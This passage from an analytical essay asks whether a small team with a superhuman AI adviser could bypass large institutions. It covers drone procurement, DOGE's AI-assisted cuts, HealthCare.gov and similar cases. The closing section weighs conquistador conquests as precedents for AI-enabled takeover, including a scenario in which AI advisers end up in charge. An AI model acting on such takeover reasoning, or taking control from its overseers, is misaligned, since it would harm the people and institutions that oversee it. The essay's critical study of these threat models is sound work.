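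But by the August 2025 deadline, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). That figure comes from one former official, who also said that thousands more were on contract. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the exact number is classified, and the Pentagon's inspector general has not published any version of its evaluation. Hicks and Sherman, who had left in January 2025, write that they cannot say whether industry met the goal.

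Official and congressional sources put much of the blame on money. Replicator needed about $1 billion over two years, a small sum for the Pentagon. But Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which left spending largely limited to existing purposes. The Pentagon therefore asked to move $300 million from other programmes, a transfer large enough to need the consent of the senior members of four congressional committees.

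*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025) draws on 29 interviews with officials and outside experts. It found that the armed services resisted most once they learned that they would pay for much of the programme with money from their own programmes. The services also had to plan training and maintenance for the new vehicles, which were not suited to test ranges built for crewed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service adds that skeptics point to the Pentagon's long record of prototypes that never reach the field.

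Some of the machines may also have been poor choices. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some proved unreliable, some were too expensive or too slow to make in quantity, and some were only concepts when officials chose them. Haley and colleagues found that the aircraft the Pentagon had named publicly were already on the market or close to it. Both accounts could be right, since the Pentagon has named only some of the systems. A good adviser might have steered officials away from the weak ones and warned them which makers could not raise output, but Congress would still have passed the budget late.

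Replicator's defenders told The Washington Times that its more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys things. Its later history gives them some support. In 2025 the whole portfolio moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, The Washington Times reported. The group's director told the Senate that he relied on "hand-selected experts" and that the group should link what troops need to what industry can make (Marks (2026), *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*). The group started with $225 million, and the Pentagon then requested $54.6 billion for it for the 2027 financial year, about 240 times as much (Trimble, *Pentagon’s Little-known DAWG Fetches $54.6B In Spending Plan*).

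In July 2026 the Pentagon put the group under a single manager, along with the Defense Innovation Unit and a counter-drone task force. The Pentagon plans to open an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by October 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). By then, four years after Hicks and her adviser began talking, the workaround will itself have become a large institution.

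Deliveries have grown too. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to its forces in the Middle East that year for about $782 million, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*. But more than 24,000 of these were defences against drones, and only about 1,400 were attack drones or uncrewed vessels, the kinds of machine originally promised.

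### Winning a contest and filling an order

Drone Dominance, a separate $1.1 billion Pentagon programme, buys small attack drones from the winners of a series of contests. In the first contest, early in 2026, a London company with a Ukrainian design came first with 99.3 points out of 100, and the Californian firm Neros came second with 87.5. By early June the Pentagon had ordered 20,000 drones from ten companies, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026). Neros had shipped all 2,400 drones in its order. The other nine companies, including the top scorer, had together shipped about 560 of the remaining 17,600.

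These companies had all shown they could make a working example, but component shortages then slowed their deliveries (Roblin, 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). For the second contest, in August, each company had to supply 120 drones within about five weeks, and the judges also considered its manufacturing and supply chain (ExecutiveGov, *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*).

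The new test is better, but it still covers only a small part of the job. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon intends to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. It picked five winners in each of two categories, so each company would supply at least 6,000 on average. At the contest's pace of 24 a week, that would take a company nearly five years.

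The programme's planners expect unit costs to fall much as the learning curve predicts. They want the price per drone to fall from $5,000 to about $3,000 as each round of orders grows from 30,000 to 150,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. A fivefold increase is 2.3 doublings, so the price would have to fall by about 20 per cent with each doubling in the size of a round. No one has yet shown that American factories can meet this target.

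### Ukraine's workshops

Ukraine is the best evidence for small teams at the supply stage. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had about seven drone makers by its government's count. Volunteers began assembling drones in flats and garages, and by early 2025 officials counted about 500 manufacturers. The government reported that they made 2.2 million drones in 2024, or about 180,000 a month. The Congressional Research Service still repeats an estimate from early in the war of up to 10,000 a month.

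Split evenly among 500 firms, 2.2 million drones a year is about a dozen per firm per day, which a workshop can manage. Actual output is much more concentrated. The largest makers report tens of thousands a month, so several of the workshops have become factories. But the country started by letting hundreds of small manufacturers compete, rather than relying on one large one, and use at the front showed within weeks which designs worked.

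The job suited small teams unusually well. One drone does not have to fit together with the next, so workshops could work separately, without the coordination an aircraft programme needs. The government was a guaranteed buyer with an urgent need, and in 2023 it let drone makers earn profits of up to 25 per cent on state contracts, giving a whole industry the kind of exemption Eisenhower gave one team.

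The workshops also depended on large factories in China, which supplied most of their motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards and had already made such parts by the million for toys and camera drones. Hicks and Sherman write that one Chinese company, DJI, had all but cornered the world market for small drones and many of their components. Ukrainian workshops could therefore build drones at low cost from the start, because their suppliers had already learned to make the parts cheaply. The American contest winners have to move their supply chains to the United States, which partly explains why their drones cost several times as much as typical Ukrainian ones, though the specifications also differ.

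That dependence has also been a weakness, because China tightened its controls on drone parts in 2024. Ukrainian firms began making more of their own, and in March 2025 the manufacturer Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 drones that it said contained only Ukrainian components. Those components come from other Ukrainian factories, so the change adds workers to the total. The government has said that the whole defence industry employs about 300,000 people, but not how many of them make drones.

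A few drones can matter a great deal, as in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian air bases, but an army at war uses them up constantly. Ukraine made about 6,000 a day in 2024. To match that, a sponsor would need something like Ukraine's whole industry and its foreign suppliers.

### Steering large firms

Covid-19 vaccine development combined a small headquarters with very large manufacturers. Moderna, an American company with about 800 employees, settled the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. It finished the first batch for human trials on 7 February. Testing, which included trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, took most of the year, and regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Moderna could not have supplied a country alone, so it hired Lonza, a large Swiss manufacturer, to help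 produce the doses.

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to shorten this last stage. Moncef Slaoui, a former pharmaceutical executive, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran it. An organisation chart from that summer listed about 90 leaders, most of them from the Defense Department. The operation backed six candidates from different companies instead of developing its own vaccine, and promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. It also paid several companies to begin large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so the government would have lost the money spent on any that failed.

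The headquarters also used powers that no private sponsor has. It put vaccine companies ahead of other customers for scarce supplies, and army engineers oversaw factory expansions. It still missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021. Congress's auditors counted 63.7 million by the end of that month. But Americans began receiving vaccines in December 2020, eleven months after Moderna finished its design, and within a few months the country had more doses than people who wanted them.

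An earlier Pentagon programme worked in a similar way. In 2007 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, made buying mine-resistant vehicles the department's top priority, although he recalled that no senior official supported him. The military bought tens of thousands, and Hicks and Sherman report that casualties among troops riding in them were about 75 per cent lower than in ordinary Humvees. The manufacturers used only proven technology and built vehicles while testing continued. However, the Marine Corps' programme manager doubted that most other programmes could repeat the success, because they would not have constant support from the top or a nearly unlimited budget.

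If a sponsor needs a steady supply, an adviser probably helps more by steering large organisations than by avoiding them. Much of the money and labour goes into production, so a small improvement there can be worth more than a perfect design. Warp Speed bought six vaccines partly because nobody could say which would work, and an adviser that could predict even the likely failures would have saved billions of dollars. It might also have predicted which supplies would run short, early enough for someone to build another factory. A small headquarters can act on such advice by changing a few large orders.

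Steering, though, requires authority or a great deal of money. Hicks had more authority than almost any other sponsor, but she still had to wait for Congress. Warp Speed had emergency funding and a public that wanted the product. A private sponsor can steer manufacturers only by paying them, and each manufacturer will weigh the sponsor's order against its other customers' orders.

### If machines replace the workforce

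The best reply to this argument is that factories may soon need far fewer people. Robots already weld most car bodies. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi says its phone factory near Beijing, which can make ten million phones a year, runs around the clock with almost nobody on the production line. If AI systems could run every kind of factory this way, a few people might control a supply that once took 125,000 workers to produce.

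That may well happen, but it assumes far more than an adviser. A factory without workers needs an AI agent that controls machines from second to second, and machines that can do the awkward jobs people still do, such as repairs and wiring. Somebody also has to make the machines. Xiaomi's factory assembles parts that other companies' employees produce. The world installed only a little over half a million industrial robots in 2024, nearly all for customers who had work for them.

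Defenders can answer that robots will eventually build robots. Suppose a sponsor owns 1,000 machines that can do anything a worker can, including making copies of themselves. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak workforce would take seven doublings, which is seven years if the machines double every year and 21 months if they double every three months. The doubling time depends on how fast mines, power stations and chip factories can expand alongside the robots, and nobody has measured it because no such machines exist. Yudkowsky's argument about commercial orders also depends on machines copying themselves.

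An adviser without robots could still reduce the number of workers a project needs. It could guide ordinary people through unfamiliar tasks step by step, although the novices in the biology laboratory gained little from such help. If it had doubled the output of everyone on the Manhattan Project, the project would still have employed more than 60,000 people at its peak. Even a sponsor who expects robots to take over eventually must get the first thousand robots from large manufacturers and their suppliers, because for now no one else can make them.

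## Small teams sent in to change large institutions

Large institutions also do work that no sponsor can buy or build elsewhere, so a sponsor that wants to improve that work has to send its team into the institution. For example, only a tax authority can collect a country's taxes, so a sponsor can't improve collection by setting up a rival office.

Changing a large institution is a different job from Kelly Johnson's. He wanted engines and pilots from the Air Force and wasn't trying to reform it, so an exemption from its rules was enough. A team that wants to change an institution, or give it orders, has to get other people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, and an exemption doesn't make them do it. Legislatures decide what an agency must do and what it may spend. People who lose out from a change can go to court, and unions contest dismissals. The existing staff also know things that newcomers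 don't, such as why a form exists or which old computer has to stay on.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

On 20 January 2025, the day he took office, President Trump turned the US Digital Service, a small government technology office, into the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE. He ordered it to cut staff, spending and regulation, and set 4 July 2026 as its last day. Elon Musk led it for the first few months. Auditors have identified 206 people who worked for it, but several agencies' records are missing, so the true number may be higher.

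Musk first spoke of cutting $2 trillion, later of $1 trillion, and by April 2025 of $150 billion in the following financial year. No team could have reached the first target, however good its advice. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025), the government spent $7.01 trillion in the 2025 financial year. Social Security, the two main public health programmes, defence and interest on the debt accounted for $5.125 trillion of it. If DOGE had abolished everything else, including veterans' hospitals, air traffic control and every research grant, it would have saved $1.885 trillion a year.

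DOGE's website eventually claimed savings of $215 billion, according to MeriTalk's *White House Does Not Plan Final DOGE Report As Agency Nears End*. About half of that, $110 billion, appeared on a page called the Wall of Receipts, which listed cancelled contracts, grants and leases. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined the list and found that, for 96 per cent of the grant savings, DOGE had not published enough information for the auditors to check its method. Of the 264 leases, 108 were already being wound up when DOGE began. DOGE also claimed $1.7 billion for a computer services contract at military hospitals that the Defense Department had neither cancelled nor reduced.

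GAO found potential savings in some of the contracts it reviewed. But according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Suffers Fresh DOGE Humiliation in Bombshell Report*, nearly $35 billion of the $61 billion DOGE claimed to have saved on contracts came from contracts that agencies had not cancelled or that the auditors could not verify. Agencies may have trimmed some of the contracts they kept, so the real savings are somewhere between zero and the amount claimed. DOGE did not answer the auditors' questions.

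Federal spending still rose by $275 billion in 2025, or $203 billion after adjusting for payments that fell into a different year because of a weekend. It rose by another $386 billion in 2026, to $7.40 trillion, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026).

DOGE may still have saved money despite these totals, since spending might have risen faster without it. In 2025 the three largest benefit programmes and interest grew by $328 billion, more than the whole adjusted increase, so all other spending fell by $125 billion. But that includes a $233 billion fall in the Education Department's spending, mostly because officials revised the estimated cost of student loans. Outside that department, this other spending rose by about $108 billion.

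DOGE had a clearer effect on staff numbers. Layoffs, buyouts and early retirement contributed to the departure of more than 260,000 employees, according to WTOP News' *The true impact of the Trump administration’s efforts to gut the federal government may never be known* (2026). If each had cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits and nobody had replaced them, the government would save $39 billion a year, which is only about half of one per cent of federal spending.

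### Reviewing contracts and grants with AI

In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, counted 76,000 contracts. At half an hour each, reading them would keep about 240 people busy for a month. This is a very large amount of thinking work, so using AI for it was reasonable.

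ProPublica obtained the program that DOGE used. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, wrote it on his second day on the job. It gave older OpenAI models only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and asked whether the VA could do without the service. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Lavingia's instructions did not explain how the VA worked or which contracts the law required, and the program marked a core part of the agency's purchasing system as dispensable.

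Lavingia admitted mistakes and said he would never recommend simply doing what the program suggested. He said that VA staff had corrected the errors and that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it. The VA praised the review as common sense. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Nobody outside the VA knows how much the program influenced those decisions.

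A better model that read whole contracts would avoid most of these errors, but it would still miss whatever the staff knew but had not written down. In a round of cuts before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an email limited each defence to 255 characters.

DOGE also used AI at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars, writers and museums. Trump had ordered agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. For each grant, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that they did not tell ChatGPT what they meant by the term. ChatGPT labelled an anthology of stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union as DEI. In the first three days of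 April 2025, more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million ended. DOGE had put the acting chairman's signature on the termination letters.

### What the courts decided

In May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the government's cancellation of humanities grants violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection (McMahon, 2026). The government had argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's directives and cutting discretionary spending. It also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon answered that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

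McMahon also found that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Congress had given the power to award them to NEH's chair, who normally has to consult a council of private citizens first. It had not allowed anyone to revoke awards wholesale because a new administration disagreed with them. DOGE sent the letters in three days, but the lawsuits over them lasted more than a year. McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately, so a quick, unlawful cut can still do lasting harm to the people it affects.

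Courts have applied similar limits to agencies acting without DOGE. In August 2026 an evenly divided appeals court restored an order protecting about $20 billion in climate grants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants*. In November a Massachusetts judge refused to suspend her ruling that the government cannot end grants solely because the president's priorities have changed, as Manganis (2026) reports in *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*.

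The administration has won some cases too. In the summer of 2025 the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, and let agencies keep planning mass layoffs that unions had challenged. An appeals court also lifted a block on a broad funding freeze, but only because the government had already withdrawn the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

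### How DOGE ended, and the case for it

In November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office said DOGE no longer existed (Reuters, *DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025), but federal employees told Fortune (2025) that its work continued. Some of its leaders had taken permanent government jobs, and by 2026 it was working mainly on the government's technology, much as the US Digital Service had. It reached its official end date in July 2026.

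Russell Vought, the president's budget director, told Congress in June 2026 that DOGE had made "really important strides". He said Congress had since passed many of the reductions DOGE found, some through ordinary budgets and some through a rescissions package, a law that takes back money Congress has already approved. That package, passed in July 2025, cancelled about $9 billion. Defenders can add that DOGE moved faster than President Clinton's reform programme, which worked with Congress and career civil servants and took most of eight years to remove some 400,000 posts. Many of those posts would have gone anyway as the armed forces shrank after the Cold War.

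But DOGE moved fast partly because it cut staff without working out who was needed. FedScoop's *No plans for a DOGE after-action report, Russell Vought says* reports that the health department planned to hire 12,000 people after cutting nearly 21,000. It also cites an estimate by Democratic Senate staff that DOGE wasted $21.7 billion in its first six months. Vought said DOGE had cost nothing. Neither side is neutral, and with no final report planned, nobody is likely to settle DOGE's net cost or savings soon.

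### The rescue of HealthCare.gov

The office that Trump turned into DOGE grew out of a much narrower job, fixing the HealthCare.gov website. The US government opened the site on 1 October 2013 so that people in 36 states could buy health insurance under President Obama's reforms. Six people managed to enrol on the first day. The agency in charge had hired dozens of contractors, and nobody clearly led them.

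Later that month the White House asked Jeffrey Zients, a businessman who had run the budget office, to organise a rescue, and he promised that the site would work for most users by the end of November. One contractor took charge of the others. A handful of engineers came from technology companies, including Mikey Dickerson of Google. Federal rules did not let them volunteer, so they joined the payroll of an existing government contractor. They installed tools that showed everyone which parts were failing, and met the existing teams twice a day. Dickerson's rules for these meetings required the people who knew most about a problem to do the talking, whatever their rank.

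| Measure | Before the repairs | By 1 December 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to load a page | 8 seconds | under 1 second |
| Requests that failed | 6% | under 1% |
| Time the site was available | 43% | 95% |

These are the government's own figures, but enrolment supports them. About 27,000 people chose a plan through the site in October, and more than five million had done so by the following April. Approaching deadlines explain part of the rise, but not how the site handled it. The rescue was incomplete, because parts of the system for paying insurers had not been built, so for months the government paid them based on estimates.

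The outsiders wrote only some of the repairs. Several hundred people already knew the code, and the outsiders mostly helped them fix the right things in the right order. A superhuman adviser could probably have given much of that help, and might have found the faults in a day. People would also have been willing to listen to it, since the president, the agency and the contractors all wanted the site to work.

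### The Prime Minister's Delivery Unit

Tony Blair had a less urgent problem after his re-election in 2001. His departments were slow to deliver the better hospitals, schools, policing and railways he had promised. He set up a Delivery Unit of about 40 people under Michael Barber, an education adviser, to track about 20 targets in four departments.

For each target, the unit agreed on a number and a date with the department, then plotted where the figure should be each month if the plan was working. If the figure fell behind, a few people spent some weeks visiting hospitals or police forces to find out why. Every two or three months, Blair met the minister responsible and went through the charts. The unit could not give orders or hand out money, so it relied on ministers knowing that the prime minister would ask about the figures.

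In 2002 roughly one patient in five spent more than four hours in an English emergency department, and by 2005 about one in fifty did. Health spending was also rising fast, so the improvement can't all be credited to Barber's unit. Carol Propper and other economists tested the related targets for planned operations by comparing England with Scotland, where spending also rose but hospitals were not punished for missing targets. Long waits fell further in England. The comparison measures the combined effect of targets and penalties, so it doesn't show how much Barber's staff contributed.

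Some of the reported improvement was not real. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found evidence that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the clock would not start, and that others brought in extra staff for the week when officials measured waiting times. The government also missed some targets. It wanted 80 per cent of 11-year-olds to reach the expected standard in English by 2002, but only 75 per cent did, and by 2005 the figure was 79 per cent. Teachers had to change how they taught millions of children to meet that target, which takes longer than reorganising a hospital's reception desk.

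### What the narrower teams had

| | DOGE | HealthCare.gov rescue | Delivery Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cut spending and staff across the government | Make one website work | Meet about 20 agreed targets |
| Source of authority | Presidential orders, with disputed legal power over grants | Contracts the agency had already signed | The prime minister's attention |
| Permanent staff | Often had little say | Did most of the repairs | Agreed the plans and ran the services |
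| Result | $215 billion claimed, much of it unverified | Failures cut from 6% to under 1% | Hospital waits fell sharply, but the English target failed |

The comparison is unfair to DOGE in one respect, because a team that comes to abolish jobs can't expect cooperation the way a team that comes to help can, however politely it behaves. DOGE's defenders could say that the staff would have used any consultation to delay the cuts until the president lost interest, and they might be right. But larger jobs need more help. Twenty people can repair a website if a few hundred others cooperate, whereas nobody can sensibly review 76,000 contracts without help from the people who use them.

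The two narrower teams also left legal powers with the people who already held them. When the Delivery Unit found that a hospital was failing, the minister acted under powers Parliament had already granted. Neither team needed to give orders, so neither had to ask whether it could do so lawfully.

### Pockets of effectiveness

Some small groups change an institution from inside, without anyone sending them in. Researchers use the term "pockets of effectiveness" for offices that work well in states where most offices do not. In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell studied several in Ghana, including parts of the finance ministry and the central bank, and compared them with historical cases in China, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria.

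She argues that even a weak state employs some people who want to do the job properly, but that they are usually scattered. Suppose one official in ten is like this and a ministry assigns staff at random to offices of 20. The average office has two such people, who soon learn to avoid attention. The chance that they make up at least half of a given office is less than one in 100,000. A pocket forms when somebody has enough control over hiring to bring such people together. They then set the office's customs, which newcomers adopt.

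Such an office also needs protection, which often comes from a patron who depends on its work, such as a president who needs reliable budget figures or tax revenue. Nigeria's food and drug agency, one of McDonnell's cases, had that kind of support when Dora Akunyili took it over in 2001. She replaced corrupt staff and attacked the trade in fake medicines. Despite the president's support, gunmen fired at her car in 2003, and she narrowly survived.

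The same arithmetic helps to explain why pockets seldom spread. A ministry with 1,000 staff has 100 of these officials, enough to fill five offices out of fifty, and filling those five takes such people away from the other 45. A pocket can train more, as McDonnell stresses, but training takes years, and large intakes dilute the customs that made the office work. The patron may not want more pockets either, because a ruler who needs an honest central bank may still prefer other ministries to go on providing jobs for supporters. Sam Hickey and his colleagues compared five African countries and found most of the effective agencies in finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. They also found that these agencies rose and declined with the politics around them.

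An adviser could help a pocket form by spotting promising officials in old records, if its sponsor had access to those records. It could also train recruits faster. But the head of the office would still need the power to hire and fire, and a patron willing to defend the result.

### What better advice would change

A superhuman adviser would be very useful to a team inside a large institution. It could read every statute, contract and court ruling that bears on a plan and point out any unlawful steps. It could write the regulation, the budget request and the answers to objections. It might also find an order of steps that lets five offices work at once, as Replicator's officials did.

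Suppose officials take six months to draft a new federal regulation and another six to answer public comments and write the final version. The White House may also take up to 90 days for each of two reviews, the public usually gets 60 days to comment, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication. The total is about 21 months. An adviser that did all the drafting and answered the comments instantly would bring it down to nine. Reviewers with advisers of their own might shorten the process further, but the public would still get its 60 days to comment.

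An adviser that finds the right rule will often find that it forbids the plan. A capable adviser would have told DOGE that Congress had not given it power over humanities grants. The administration could then have asked the endowment's chair to steer new grants elsewhere, or asked Congress to take the money back. Both routes are slower, and the chair or Congress could have refused. Good advice would have prevented a defeat in court, but it would not have given DOGE the result it wanted in April 2025.

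Persuasion is the hardest case to judge. An adviser that understood every legislator's concerns might win a sponsor extra votes by suggesting compromises that no human negotiator would find. But opponents can have advisers too. Some refusals reflect real conflicts of interest, and a person who will lose a job or a grant may understand the argument and still vote against the change. Persuasion can make consent more likely, but the sponsor still needs that consent unless it is prepared to seize the state illegally.

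The third premise, that a small team avoids institutional delay, is therefore true only under some conditions. It holds fairly well for a team that works alongside an institution and has a patron's exemption from its rules. A team inside an institution can avoid delay caused by confusion, poor coordination or slow drafting if the staff want the job done, as they did at HealthCare.gov. The premise fails where the delay comes from other people's right to decide. A sponsor who wants to change what a government does usually needs those people's agreement, and larger changes require more of them to agree.

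## Small forces and the seizure of power

A sponsor who cannot win an institution's consent might try to seize it by force. If the goal is a decisive strategic advantage, the fourth premise of the workaround argument must still hold. Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could gain such an advantage without first outproducing much of the world. But a few small forces have taken over empires far richer than themselves, and some writers on AI think a small group with superhuman advice could do the same.

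### Three conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, compared three conquests from the early sixteenth century in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He was answering people who thought nobody could take over the world without more power than everyone else combined.

| Commander | European soldiers | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
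| Hernán Cortés | About 500 in 1519, about 1,000 by 1521 | The Aztec empire, with several million people | Took the capital, Tenochtitlan, in about two years |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | The Inca empire, which was larger still | Captured the emperor at their first meeting, then ruled through puppets. Resistance lasted until 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Trading states around the Indian Ocean | Took a chain of ports for Portugal by 1513 |

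Kokotajlo calls these men successful only in the sense that they achieved their aims, which for the Spaniards included enslaving the people they conquered.

Better weapons helped the conquistadors, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were enough. He does not think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, although they knew the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guesses that they would have lacked the Spaniards' strategic and diplomatic skill. The invaders judged well whom they could recruit, threaten or deceive, while the local rulers often misjudged them. Kokotajlo attributes the difference to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been capturing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century.

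His explanation fits the workaround argument because an adviser can supply strategy and diplomacy. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them. In his version, the side with advisers wins, but the advisers end up in charge.

### Disease, horses and the expeditions that failed

Matthew Barnett, one of Kokotajlo's readers, objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war, which was just ending when Pizarro arrived. By some estimates the epidemic killed 60 to 90 per cent of the population within a few years.

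Kokotajlo replied that even a 90 per cent loss would have left the Spaniards hopelessly outnumbered. If the empire had ten million people, Pizarro had one soldier for every 60,000 of them before the epidemic and one for every 6,000 afterwards. Barnett answered that a society which loses nine people in ten also loses its chain of command, so its power falls by much more than that. Their disagreement depends on whether local factions would have joined the invaders without the epidemic. In Mexico they probably would have. Cortés had taken the emperor hostage and found allies before smallpox arrived, and many of the Aztecs' subjects hated their rulers. In Peru the epidemic caused the civil war that divided the Incas, so disease seems to have mattered more there.

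Kokotajlo pointed out that Afonso had no help from disease. For a while he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he removed the caveat after reading three histories of the period. Removing it seems too confident for Peru, although he is right that civil wars are common enough for an ambitious outsider to find one.

Some military historians think he underrates the conquerors' equipment. Horses, steel and disciplined formations would have given almost any army from Europe or Asia an overwhelming advantage in the Americas. The Portuguese had ships that nobody in the Indian Ocean could match. If equipment explains most of their success, the conquests are weaker evidence for the power of advice, because an adviser can design a warship but the sponsor still has to get it built.

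Kokotajlo also defends his choice of cases, arguing that three conquerors from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence and that the conquistadors had few failures. But they had some notable ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the Spanish force that Cortés defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528. Four members of his expedition reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto, who had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, landed in Florida in 1539 with more than 600 men to search for another empire to conquer. He and about half of his men died. Afonso himself failed to take Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

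De Soto had the weapons and experience that Kokotajlo credits for Pizarro's success, but he did not find a large state whose ruler he could capture and whose taxes and labour he could then control. A centralised empire may have been easier to seize than hundreds of separate towns.

Other critics note that Afonso conquered ports, not civilisations. Kokotajlo replies that the port of Malacca was a city-state with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had, and that in several battles the enemy had more cannon. These are good points about winning battles, but a port is unusually easy for a small force to hold, because the garrison has only a town to defend and can be supplied by sea.

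### Other people's armies

At the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so his 1,000 Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his army. The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state the Aztecs had never conquered. The Tlaxcalans brought their own commanders and supplies, and gave Cortés a place to recover after the Aztecs drove him out of the capital. He had also absorbed the survivors of Narváez's force, which had been twice the size of his own. Pizarro needed Inca generals and puppet emperors, and Afonso had local allies as well as reinforcements from Portugal.

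The conquests are therefore poor evidence that a small team can do without large organisations, but they do show that a small group can sometimes get control of organisations others have built. A defender of the fourth premise can fairly say that this is all a sponsor needs. Bostrom distinguishes the people who control a project from the people who work on it, and here a few hundred men controlled a war that 100,000 fought.

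But recruiting allies is slower and less certain than giving orders to a team, and allies have their own aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and Spain later broke the treaties it had made with them. Future allies could learn from that, particularly if they had advisers too.

When an American naval squadron arrived in 1853 to force Japan to trade, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government. The shogun, who held the real power, kept away from the visitors. Japan gave in on trade but, unlike the conquistadors' opponents, was never conquered. Kokotajlo thinks good information helped, though he does not rely heavily on the case, and the Americans probably did not want to rule Japan anyway. Still, if the conquistadors won partly because they understood their opponents better than their opponents understood them, a sponsor loses that advantage once the other side has an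 equally good adviser.

### A brief advantage

William McRaven, a Navy SEAL officer who later commanded all American special operations forces, studied eight famous raids in *Spec Ops* (1995) to explain how a small attacking force can beat a larger or well-defended one. The attackers need what he called relative superiority, a decisive advantage at a particular moment, which they usually gain through surprise, speed and long rehearsal. They must keep it until the job is done, and if they lose it they can seldom get it back.

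A small force can have this advantage because the defenders are rarely all in the right place and ready to fight. Suppose 60 attackers surprise a base with 1,000 defenders, of whom only 20 are close by and alert. At first, the attackers outnumber the defenders they face three to one. If ten more defenders join the fight every minute, the two sides are equal in number after four minutes. After twenty minutes, the attackers face 220 defenders and can probably no longer succeed.

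One of McRaven's cases is the German attack in May 1940 on Eben-Emael, a Belgian fort with several hundred defenders. About 80 soldiers landed on its roof in gliders and disabled its most important guns within half an hour. But the fort surrendered only the next day, after regular German troops had arrived. The glider troops could not have held it for long, but they did not have to because an army was on its way.

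A superhuman adviser could make such raids more likely to succeed by finding a better moment or a plan that takes three minutes instead of six, but it could not stop the defenders from responding. Raids suit goals that a small force can achieve before that response, such as freeing hostages or destroying equipment, but not governing a country.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from inside Russia. The targets included bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. President Zelenskyy said the operation had taken 18 months and nine days to prepare. Ukraine used 117 drones, about as many as it made in an average half hour in 2024. The drones struck four bases, the farthest more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. A fifth attack failed when the truck carrying the drones caught fire on the way.

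CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers* that the Ukrainian government said the drones had damaged or destroyed 34 per cent of the aircraft that carry Russia's cruise missiles. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, compared Ukrainian claims with satellite images and foreign officials' statements. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, returned to the question three months later in *Caught in the “Spiderweb”* (2025).

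| Who made the estimate | Aircraft |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's security service | 41 hit, with $7 billion of damage |
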